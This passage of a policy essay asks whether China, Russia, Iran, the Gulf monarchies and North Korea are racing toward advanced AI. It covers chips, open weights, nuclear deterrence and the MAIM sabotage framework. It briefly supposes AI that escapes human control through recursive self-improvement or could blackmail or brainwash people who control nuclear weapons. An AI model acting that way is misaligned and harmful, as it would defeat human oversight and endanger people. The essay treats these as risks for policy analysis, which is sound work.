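Some company leaders are much bolder. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has described three routes his company hopes will lead to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Brookings treats the two men as exceptions. Qian finds more companies with the same aim, including Z.ai, whose chief executive explained his plan for AGI shortly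 before the company went public.

Other Chinese developers sound more modest, partly because they use the term "AGI" differently. Graylin found that they generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. But a system that could do most human work would be AGI by the usual definition, so a developer could be trying to build AGI without any interest in building superintelligence.

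American companies increasingly hope to reach superhuman AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successor. Many Chinese researchers expect robots to matter more. In this approach, a system predicts what an action will do in the physical world, tries it, and learns from the result. This is slower, because a robot needs time to carry out each action, but it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian suspects that this fit is part of its appeal.

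However, Chinese labs are working on AI that improves itself too, though they usually don't call it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring mainly about sales, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Automated coding is useful to a company whatever it thinks about AGI, so China could get close to self-improving AI without anyone in Beijing deciding to build it.

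Chinese AI companies are also becoming harder to separate from the state. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Graylin reports that its valuation depends partly on expected government support. Central and local governments want shares in other start-ups. Beijing could probably stop any of these companies from pursuing superintelligence, so letting them try is a kind of policy. But permission requires little of a government, so it is poor evidence that China is racing as a nation to build superintelligence.

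Accounts differ on how seriously China takes the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" there mostly means security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from the labs' priorities. Triolo, writing in the same collection, saw a big change since 2025, with Shanghai researchers building tests for advanced models and a Beijing institute studying catastrophic and even existential risks. One leading safety researcher joked that he could have written the safety passages of Xi's speech himself. Both accounts could be right if the people who study the danger don't yet influence what the labs build. A leadership that doesn't take loss of control seriously has little reason to hold back, even if its rivals do.

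### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was similar in 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI found that early in the year, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months.

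Comparisons made just after a Chinese model is released can overstate its standing. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July 2026. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models.

Test scores make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7 per cent. In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A few points on a test can still take months to make up, and an average can hide a large weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found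 Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. A government that fears an attack would care more about that result than about average test scores.

All these comparisons use released models, so they leave out anything that companies keep for themselves.

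The gap may now be growing. In November 2026 Washington and American AI companies moved against Chinese developers' reliance on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. It is too early to measure the effect of the new restrictions.

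### Where the compute comes from

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. Developers at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that these were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still trained their top models mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Moonshot, for example, has allegedly used Blackwells in Southeast Asia.

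To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei is connecting as many as 8,192 of them to work like one computer. It expected to have the full system ready in the last quarter of 2026. Z.ai has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, so Chinese companies can train advanced models without Nvidia, though engineers need a lot of extra time to adapt the models to Huawei's chips.

The quantity of chips is a bigger problem for China. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. Feith argues for American dominance in AI, but he also points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the chip shortage their main constraint.

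Chinese companies are less than a year behind despite having little compute, partly because they use it efficiently. According to Brookings, Chinese developers designed models that use only part of their network for each task, and learned to store a model's numbers in less precise forms that take up less memory. Chinese companies have also benefited from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think this is not the only explanation.

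If American companies stopped training new models, Chinese companies would, at their recent pace, reach the level of today's released American models in well under a year. Going further would be harder, because they would no longer have better models to learn from and would probably need far more compute than Huawei can supply. They might still get that compute if the democracies stopped training models but kept selling chips.

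### Giving models away, or keeping them

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) presents this as a strategy for winning through wide adoption and rapid improvement, without depending on any one breakthrough. Xi put openness at the centre of his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, argues that this amounts to rejecting the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive.

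Companies that are behind have a commercial reason to give away even a technology that might let its owner rule the world, because a free model can win customers from a slightly better one that costs money. If China takes the lead, we can test this explanation by seeing whether its companies still release free models.

Beijing has already begun to consider restricting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. Officials discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month, lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover running a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad,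 but foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. Anything already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). One stated purpose was to stop misuse of AI that can write malicious software by itself.

So far the proposal has not stopped releases. An account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public by the same day, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Public consultation on the controls ran until 15 November. If Beijing used the controls to keep its best general model in China, that would be a stronger sign of a race than anything in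 the Five-Year Plan, although Beijing could also do so because it fears hackers.

### Which rival, and who moved first?

When Chinese officials name a rival in AI, they usually name the United States. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes security flaws easier to find and exploit. He also warned that "hostile forces" might use AI against China's political system. When Xi spoke of winning the advantage, he did not say over whom.

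Military texts suggest the same. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority. It mentioned Russia's army reforms without criticism. The white paper was about weapons and military organisation, so it shows that China saw the United States as a rival and was interested in military AI, but not that it planned to build AGI. None of these texts names another dictatorship as a threat.

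If America is the rival, American policy may have shaped China's. The dates certainly look suggestive:

| American move | Chinese policy soon afterwards |
|---|---|
| April 2018: a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE | May 2018: Xi tells scientists that China can't rely on buying core technologies |
| October 2022: controls on exports of advanced AI chips | May 2023: the city of Beijing's measures on AGI |
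| July 2025: a White House AI plan titled *Winning the Race* | August 2025: the AI+ plan |
| First half of 2026: Anthropic's Mythos model, with strong hacking abilities | July 2026: talks on restricting access to top Chinese models |

But the order of events is weaker evidence than it seems. China's premier announced the AI+ initiative in March 2024, more than a year before the White House published *Winning the Race*, so that plan can't have inspired it. The 2023 measures came after the chip controls, but also after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which could explain them just as well. And China set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in the July 2017 plan, before the ZTE ban, so American sanctions didn't create that ambition, though they may have changed its form.

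The ZTE case is more convincing because Xi spoke within weeks of the ban, about the kind of technology it had cut off. Loke describes the debate that followed in China over which parts of the chip supply chain to bring home. The Mythos case is stronger still because the reporting gives a motive. According to AsiaOne, the model's ability to help with cyberattacks worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. That comes close to a true race, in which one side speeds up because of what the other has. But companies copy successful products anyway, and a government worried about hackers may want to guard its models whatever Washington does. *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that the restrictions under discussion would mirror recent American ones. That could be imitation or retaliation, or both governments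 could have seen the same danger.

We can use dates to rule out a cause when its supposed effect came first, but not to work out what Chinese leaders would have done if the Americans had acted differently. For that we would need records of the leaders' discussions, or a case in which the US government reversed a policy and the Chinese government responded.

The H200 is a small example of this. After Washington loosened its controls, Beijing limited imports of the chip rather than depend on American suppliers again. Perhaps China would have wanted its own chip industry anyway, or perhaps its leaders expected Washington to change its mind again. Chinese contacts told Graylin in July 2026 that they were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Two months earlier, Anthropic had urged American policymakers to tighten the controls while they could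 still lock in a lead over China. A Chinese official who had read that would probably want a lot of proof before believing that American companies had stopped.

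## Do authoritarian states aim their AI programmes at one another?

Chinese leaders name the United States as their rival in AI. Other authoritarian governments might still be building AI to counter China or one another. That aim would be hard to hide completely, because it should affect whom a government's officials warn about, what its engineers build, and whose chips and models it refuses to buy.

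### Russia and China

In public, Russia and China treat AI as an area for cooperation. On 16 July 2026, they and more than 25 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a world organisation for AI cooperation, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Путин* (2026) reports that in September Vladimir Putin welcomed China's proposal to pool the world's efforts on AI and its risks. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Россия и Китай договорились обмениваться опытом регулирования искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that the two countries' prime ministers met in Russia in October and agreed to follow the development of AI jointly and share their experience of regulating it.

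China and Russia's joint communiqué, *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报（全文）* (Xinhua, 2026), confirms that neither country claims any of the other's territory. It also includes a plan to align technical standards for AI, aircraft, food, cars, and oil and gas. This is weak evidence of trust, since two governments can agree on how to test a car's software while hiding their best military work from each other.

Putin's own speeches give a better idea of what worries him. On 26 November 2026 he told a Moscow conference run by Sber, Russia's largest bank, that Russia must never be in a position where somebody abroad presses a button and everything stops. He added that a foreign supplier might secretly use its software for its own ends. According to Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), he was recalling "partners" who had simply left and put Russian businesses in a difficult position. He must have meant the Western companies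 that pulled out after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

He did not mention China, but a Chinese supplier could press the same button. His complaint that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people also applies to Chinese models, because their developers train them to satisfy Chinese censors. His remedy is what RT's *Путин* (2026) calls sovereign foundation models, meaning large general models that Russians build themselves. These would make Russia less dependent on both China and the West, whichever he had in mind.

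In the same speech Putin took back his best-known remark about AI. In 2017 he had said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*). This time he said that owning the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reports that he put more weight on people and autonomous systems working together.

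A leader whose country isn't going to have the best AI has an obvious reason to say that the best AI doesn't matter. Putin can also say the opposite when it suits him. RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that a week before his November speech, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, he claimed that Russia had a "global advantage" in AI. Still, the November speech would be an odd way to prepare a country for a race to AGI. According to Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, Putin warned that the large investments AI needs might never pay off, and told the banks to take that risk into account. He hoped that AI would, among other benefits, help with Russia's shortage of workers.

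Russia already relies on China for some of its AI. The bank Sber and the search company Yandex train their own large models, but T-Bank, another big bank, made its T-Pro model by further training Qwen, which Alibaba publishes. At the start of 2025 the Kremlin published Putin's order for the government and Sber to work with China on AI.

Chips are a bigger problem for Russia. No Russian factory can make advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company that made Russia's best designs stopped producing them in 2022. American officials estimated that about 90 per cent of the microelectronics Russia imported in 2023 came from China, though their concern was missiles and tanks rather than data centres. Yandex's largest supercomputer before the invasion had 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which are roughly as fast as 500 of the later H100s. In 2024 the American company xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000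 H100s.

Smuggling has narrowed that gap a little. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped Russia 1,111 servers of a type that can hold eight H100s each. If all were full, Russia gained nearly 9,000 advanced chips in a few months, many more than Yandex had but less than a tenth of xAI's cluster. The largest clusters have grown a lot since then.

The best evidence that Russia fears China concerns spying rather than AI. In June 2025 The New York Times published details of an internal planning document from the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, in which officers called China "the enemy". CFR (2025), the American Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the FSB had started a programme called Entente-4 to counter Chinese spying. Also in June 2025, Russia's defence minister described relations with China as better than ever.

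According to NDTV, the FSB officers thought that China was trying to recruit Russian spies and obtain secret military technology, and that it was watching the war in Ukraine to learn about Western weapons. Komersant Ukrainian's *NYT* (2025) reports that the New York Times also found that Chinese hackers had regularly attacked Russian government agencies and defence companies, and that the attacks increased from May 2022.

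The document reached the newspaper through a cybercrime group called Ares Leaks, and six Western intelligence agencies vouched for it. International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia?* points out that nobody outside the group knows how it got the document. The source could have been a hacker, an unhappy Russian official or a Western spy service, which would have had reason to embarrass both governments. The document is probably genuine, but counterintelligence officers wrote it, and we would expect them to call a country that sends spies an enemy. Grey Dynamics' *Chinese Espionage Against Russia* expects the spying to continue until 2030 without doing much harm to the partnership, because both countries gain too much from working together.

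So Russia has some of the motive that the claim about rival dictatorships requires, but it fears that China will steal from it. If the FSB feared Chinese AI itself, we might expect it to warn ministries against running Qwen, or to press Putin for a data centre to match Alibaba's. Putin's remarks about foreign models come closest to this, but his example was Western.

### Iran and the Gulf monarchies

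Iran and its Arab neighbours have been much more openly hostile. Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Iran in 2016. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's most important oil plant, and both Riyadh and Washington blamed Iran. Saudi Arabia and Iran restored relations only in 2023, in a deal that China brokered.

Iran is developing military AI mostly to improve such weapons. *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026), published in August by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, lists missile guidance, satellite image processing, coordinated drone swarms and air defence. None of these four uses requires anything like AGI. State television is a bad source on how well any of this works, but a better one on what the government wants to be seen building.

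Iran's effort to put AI into its defences predates the war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026) reports that the effort sped up after Iran's confrontation with Israel in 2024. In August of that year Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, told a new cabinet that Iran must master the deeper layers of AI instead of merely using it. He suspected that the great powers would one day create an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency and that Iran would then need permission, a fear of exclusion similar to Putin's fear of the button.

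Since the war, Iranian officials have said openly that they are arming against the United States and Israel. In August 2026 the defence ministry said it was modernising its industry because of the wars the two countries had imposed on Iran, according to Press TV's *Iran modernizing its defense industry in light of recent wars* (2026). In Press TV's *AI failed in enemy’s war against Iran* (2026), a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards claimed that American AI had failed to overcome Iranian unity. But in October the supreme leader called for more AI in Iran's own security forces, which suggests that he thought AI had been more effective in the war than the spokesman claimed.

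The Gulf monarchies can't take much comfort from Iran naming other enemies. A missile that can reach Tel Aviv from western Iran can also reach Riyadh, and better guidance would make it more dangerous to both. This is a security dilemma, but it involves missiles and drones, and the natural response is to protect oil plants with air defences rather than train a large language model.

The monarchies are nevertheless spending heavily on general AI, for what they say are economic reasons. Saudi Arabia wants to depend less on oil, and in May 2025 it launched an AI company, Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund owns and its crown prince chairs. In the same month the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the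 campus, and OpenAI is to run part of it. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to Humain and G42.

Security is probably also part of the reason. The chairman of G42, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. An American government may be more willing to defend a country that houses a lot of American computing power. If Emirati leaders reason like this, the data centres are partly a response to Iran. But they would protect the UAE by tying it to an ally, and it would not matter much whether the models inside were better than Iran's.

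This arrangement leaves the monarchies dependent on Washington. To get American chips, G42 had to sell its stakes in Chinese companies and phase out Chinese equipment. It still uses Chinese software, however. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

The closest thing to an AI race between authoritarian neighbours may be between Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They have backed opposing forces in Yemen, and each wants to be the region's main centre for AI. Each probably builds faster because the other is building, which fits the definition of a race. But they are competing for customers and for chips from the same supplier, so the US government could slow both down by refusing export licences.

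### North Korea

On 29 October 2026 Kim Jong Un visited a drone exhibition and called for "absolute superiority" in drones. *Kim Urges Drone Superiority and AI in North Korean Military Modernization* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he wanted engineers to build advanced AI into unmanned weapons. North Korea's state news agency claimed that drones and missiles had struck an islet with perfect accuracy, but gave no production figures. *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones* (Reddy, 2026) notes that some of the aircraft on display were not new.

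Kim's likely targets are South Korea and the United States. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) links his remarks to tension on the border. His army has also learned what cheap drones can do from the war in Ukraine, where North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia. AI in this form is a weapon component that may help a drone recognise a tank after the enemy has jammed its radio link, but it can't design new drones.

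North Korea's hackers have used more general AI, some of it American. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude model to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies. The wages from these jobs help to fund the regime. A government that can use its enemy's best models under a false name has less need to train its own.

Those hackers also spy on North Korea's friends. In 2023 Reuters and the security company SentinelOne revealed that North Korean hackers had been inside the network of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a leading Russian missile maker, for at least five months from late 2021. In June 2024 Kim and Putin signed a treaty committing each country to help the other if attacked. Kim evidently regards Russia as both an ally and a source of secrets, as China also seems to.

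Kim's relations with China are no warmer. In 2013 he executed his uncle Jang Song Thaek, who had been the regime's main contact with Beijing, and in 2017 China voted for heavy United Nations sanctions on North Korea. Yet more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade is with China. Kim therefore has good reason to want something that neither patron can take away, and he has chosen nuclear weapons, which he can make at home. An AI programme would need a steady supply of chips, which probably only Chinese traders could get for him.

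### Selling surveillance to each other

The same governments buy and sell the technology they use to watch their own citizens. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) sees the technology's power to suppress any protest as the main danger. The United States blacklisted the Chinese camera maker Tiandy in December 2022, partly over its dealings with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In 2023, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab studied leaked documents that appeared to show a Russian company, Protei, helping an Iranian mobile operator monitor its customers.

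Beraja and colleagues, who studied Chinese police purchases, also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. They found no such pattern in imports from the United States. The buyers seem to have been worried about their own citizens, as the Chinese police were.

The trade in face recognition between authoritarian states counts against the idea that they see all AI as a weapon against each other. A government that saw it that way wouldn't sell the technology to a possible enemy, or connect a foreign company's cameras to its own police network, where the supplier might be able to watch too.

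But the cooperation may not extend to more powerful systems. Selling cameras to Iran doesn't threaten China's security, but China might well refuse to sell a model that could break into Chinese networks. Countries that trade in one decade can also become rivals in the next, as China and the Soviet Union did.

### Who could build frontier AI alone?

The table summarises these relationships. "Rivalry" means hostility between the states in that row, and "main stated adversary" means whoever officials name when they explain their programmes.

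| Pair | Rivalry | Kind of AI | Main stated adversary | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and China | Spying and mistrust behind a public partnership | Russia: domestic general models and military AI. China: near-frontier models, police and military AI | Russia: the West. China: the United States | Russia: Chinese models and electronics, smuggled Nvidia chips. China: Nvidia chips for its top models |
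| Iran and the Gulf monarchies | Open hostility, with periods of repair | Iran: missiles, drones, air defence and policing. Gulf: data centres and general models | Iran: the United States and Israel. Gulf: none, as the stated aims are economic | Iran: foreign chips and surveillance equipment. Gulf: American chips and operators, some Chinese models |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Competition for investment, opposing sides in Yemen | Data centres and general models | None | American chips for both |
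| North Korea and its patrons, China and Russia | Spying and distrust within alliances | Drones and hacking | South Korea and the United States | Chinese trade, foreign AI models |

No row in the table lists another authoritarian state as the main stated adversary. States do not always name their real adversaries, and Russia in particular has good reason to keep quiet about China while it needs Chinese goods for its war. The kinds of AI a state builds are harder to fake than its statements. Drones are useful in a war with Ukraine, Israel or South Korea, and camera networks are useful for monitoring a restless population, but neither would be much use against a Chinese superintelligence.

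Russia, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UAE could not train a frontier model without supplies from abroad. Russia, Iran and North Korea lack the chips, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE have money and electricity but need American permission to buy chips. China comes closest to managing alone, though its best models have depended mostly on Nvidia's chips.

If the democracies halted development, however, the frontier would stop moving, and a country could pass it more slowly and with worse chips. China might manage this with Huawei's chips, but Russia probably could not, because it has no equivalent of Huawei and would have to buy chips from China, the country it was trying to match.

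The Gulf monarchies would be a second, less obvious contender. Chips that American companies had already installed in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would still be there. The licences of November 2025 alone allow up to 70,000 chips, more than the lowest estimate of what Huawei would produce in 2026. If the Americans left the data centres running, Emirati engineers could use them for years, until too many chips had failed. A US government willing to stop its own companies would presumably insist on shutting those data centres too, but it might overlook them, and the UAE would have to agree.

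The other states can take part in a weaker sense by downloading open-weight models. A Russian ministry or a North Korean hacking unit can run a good Chinese model without training anything, which cheaply gives it a capable assistant for writing code or looking for security flaws. Relying on these models is a poor way to compete with China, though, because Chinese companies decide what to publish and can keep their best models for themselves.

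### If the shared adversary withdrew

Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all regard the United States as an enemy or a rival, which may be hiding how much they fear each other. We can only guess whether they would turn on one another if the United States withdrew, because nobody has seen that happen.

If the United States halted AI development, it would still have its nuclear weapons, its navy, and its bases in Japan, South Korea and the Gulf. Russia and China would therefore keep most of their reasons for standing together, and a halt on its own might change relations between them very little.

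It would change who had the strongest AI, though. If China took the lead, Russia would share a 4,200-kilometre border with the most advanced AI power. The FSB has long worried about stolen secrets, and it might come to fear what Chinese systems could do to Russian networks or even to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia would have a much stronger reason to build advanced AI but still almost no means to do it, so it would more likely rely on its warheads, keep Chinese software out of sensitive systems and look for another supplier.

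Suppose instead that the United States brought its forces home. The Gulf monarchies would lose their protector against Iran and probably their source of chips, so they would be more frightened but less able to build advanced AI. Iran would lose the enemy that justifies most of its military AI, at least if Israel also became less of a threat, and would have little reason to replace drones with a superintelligence. Kim might begin to worry more about Chinese domination than about an American invasion, but he already has nuclear weapons to deter China.

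History gives only limited support to the idea that a common enemy holds these states together. China and the Soviet Union became enemies while both were hostile to the United States. China's present partnership with Russia may depend more on trade, a settled border and the needs of the war in Ukraine than on a shared dislike of Washington. If so, the end of that war could strain the partnership more than any American action on AI.

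Relations among the three powers may already be shifting. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin held talks in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Trump, Xi and Putin's historic summit* (2026). The meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to DeCamp's *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (2026). AiF's *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards they had discussed the threats from AI. When he warned about foreign AI a week later, he still had in mind the Western companies that had left Russia. If Moscow's relations with Washington improve and it then starts removing Qwen from its ministries, the conjecture will look much stronger.

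## Could threats of sabotage or attack hold rivals back?

A regime that fears a rival's AI does not have to match it. If China took the lead and Russia could not catch up, Russia could rely on its nuclear weapons to deter China from attacking, which might let it stay out of the race altogether. Russia could also try to keep China from finishing its AI projects by sabotaging them or threatening to.

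### Do nuclear weapons make advanced AI less necessary?

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a state whose rival had superintelligence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that was nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself, however rich its enemies become.

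A superintelligence could remove the protection that nuclear weapons give a country only if it let its owner destroy all of that country's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop practically every weapon the country launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If the attacker had to destroy 100 weapons and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would destroy them all only about 37 per cent of the time. If AI raised the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent, it would destroy them all about 90 per cent of the time, but it could not find out whether the chance was 99 or 99.9 per cent until it attacked.

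The defender would also react. It could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, or move submarines into lakes such as Baikal, where no enemy navy could hunt them. Against a better missile shield, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons other than missiles. Fearon notes that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Russia responded with a new way to deliver bombs rather than a missile shield to match the American one. A dictator who feared that a rival's AI could defeat his arsenal might likewise spend his money on the arsenal rather than on matching the AI.

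The opposing case is mostly about speed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that an AI that invents and fields new weapons faster than anyone else can respond is a greater danger than any single weapon. Fearon's countermeasures take years to build, while an intelligence explosion might take months. Fearon replies that the attacker also needs factories, tests and trained crews to turn a design into a weapon. But he admits he does not know what a state could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control its warheads.

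Fearon's argument seems to apply well to Russia, which has a large and varied arsenal, and less well to North Korea, whose small arsenal gives an attacker fewer weapons to find. It doesn't apply to Iran or the Gulf monarchies, which have no known nuclear weapons. Even a secure arsenal protects only what its owner might credibly risk a nuclear war for. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and few rulers would accept much risk of nuclear war over a disputed island or a lost export market. A regime could still want advanced AI for those smaller contests, or to watch its own citizens.

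Rulers' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Another contributor to the collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first. A secure arsenal therefore gives a regime a reason to stay out of the AI race only while its ruler thinks it is secure. If he stops believing that, he may want AI to defend the arsenal.

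### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a rival tried to get sole control of superintelligence, any great power would disable the project or threaten to. They reason that it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

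They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being hit first. Sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities. They hope that a state that expected this would not make the attempt. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe the bargain this implies. Both countries would slow down, because China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather slow its AI down than fight China.

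Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state practising MAIM would act while its rival was still only building AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM depends on both sides always being ready to strike first, whereas he thinks peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike.

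Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the temptation to sabotage comes from superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had named it. In their view, MAIM adds rules to a conflict that would otherwise have none. They advise states to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, escalate in small steps, accept inspections, and avoid burying or fortifying their data centres. MAIM is therefore partly a prediction and partly advice, which makes it a little awkward to test. If two dictatorships ignored the advice and simply attacked each other's data centres, the prediction would be correct even though the policy had failed.

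A threat of sabotage or attack can stop a project only if the threatening state can detect the project and set it back. The rival must also know what is forbidden and believe the threat is serious.

### Seeing the project

A big AI data centre is hard to hide. It costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that Hendrycks and Khoja doubt anyone could easily put one underground. They also say that security at most AI companies is poor enough for a capable government to find out what is going on inside.

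It is harder to tell what a data centre is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how a government may miss the advance that lets its rival pull ahead, or may mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. Satellites can photograph a building and its power lines, but the images won't show whether a company is training a translation model or an automated scientist. Wildeford and Delaney add that engineers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites, which would make even the buildings less informative.

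Developers often can't predict what a new model will do. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a model can also gain abilities after its main training, when engineers refine it or connect it to other software. A foreign spy would have to report on an ability that the developers had not yet noticed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states enough leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to depend on spies. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and under this plan it could see the rival's AI projects only after the threat had succeeded. He thinks a state could escape this problem by threatening a visible target, perhaps outside the AI industry, but that would be the kind of blackmail states have good reason to resist.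 Hendrycks and Khoja would start with smaller interventions and increase the pressure if the rival refused to open up. That is less circular, though it means starting the sabotage with poor information.

### Agreeing on what is forbidden

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement with no people involved. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing this at once. It is sensible to fear this because it is the most likely route to both a decisive lead and a loss of control.

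But AI companies approach the line gradually. MiniMax had not crossed it when AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. It is unclear whether the company would have crossed it at 95 per cent, or at 99 per cent with one engineer approving the results. Critics call this salami slicing, because a developer can advance in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late. If a recursion produced a decisive weapon within weeks, a rival would have almost no time to notice it, argue about it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

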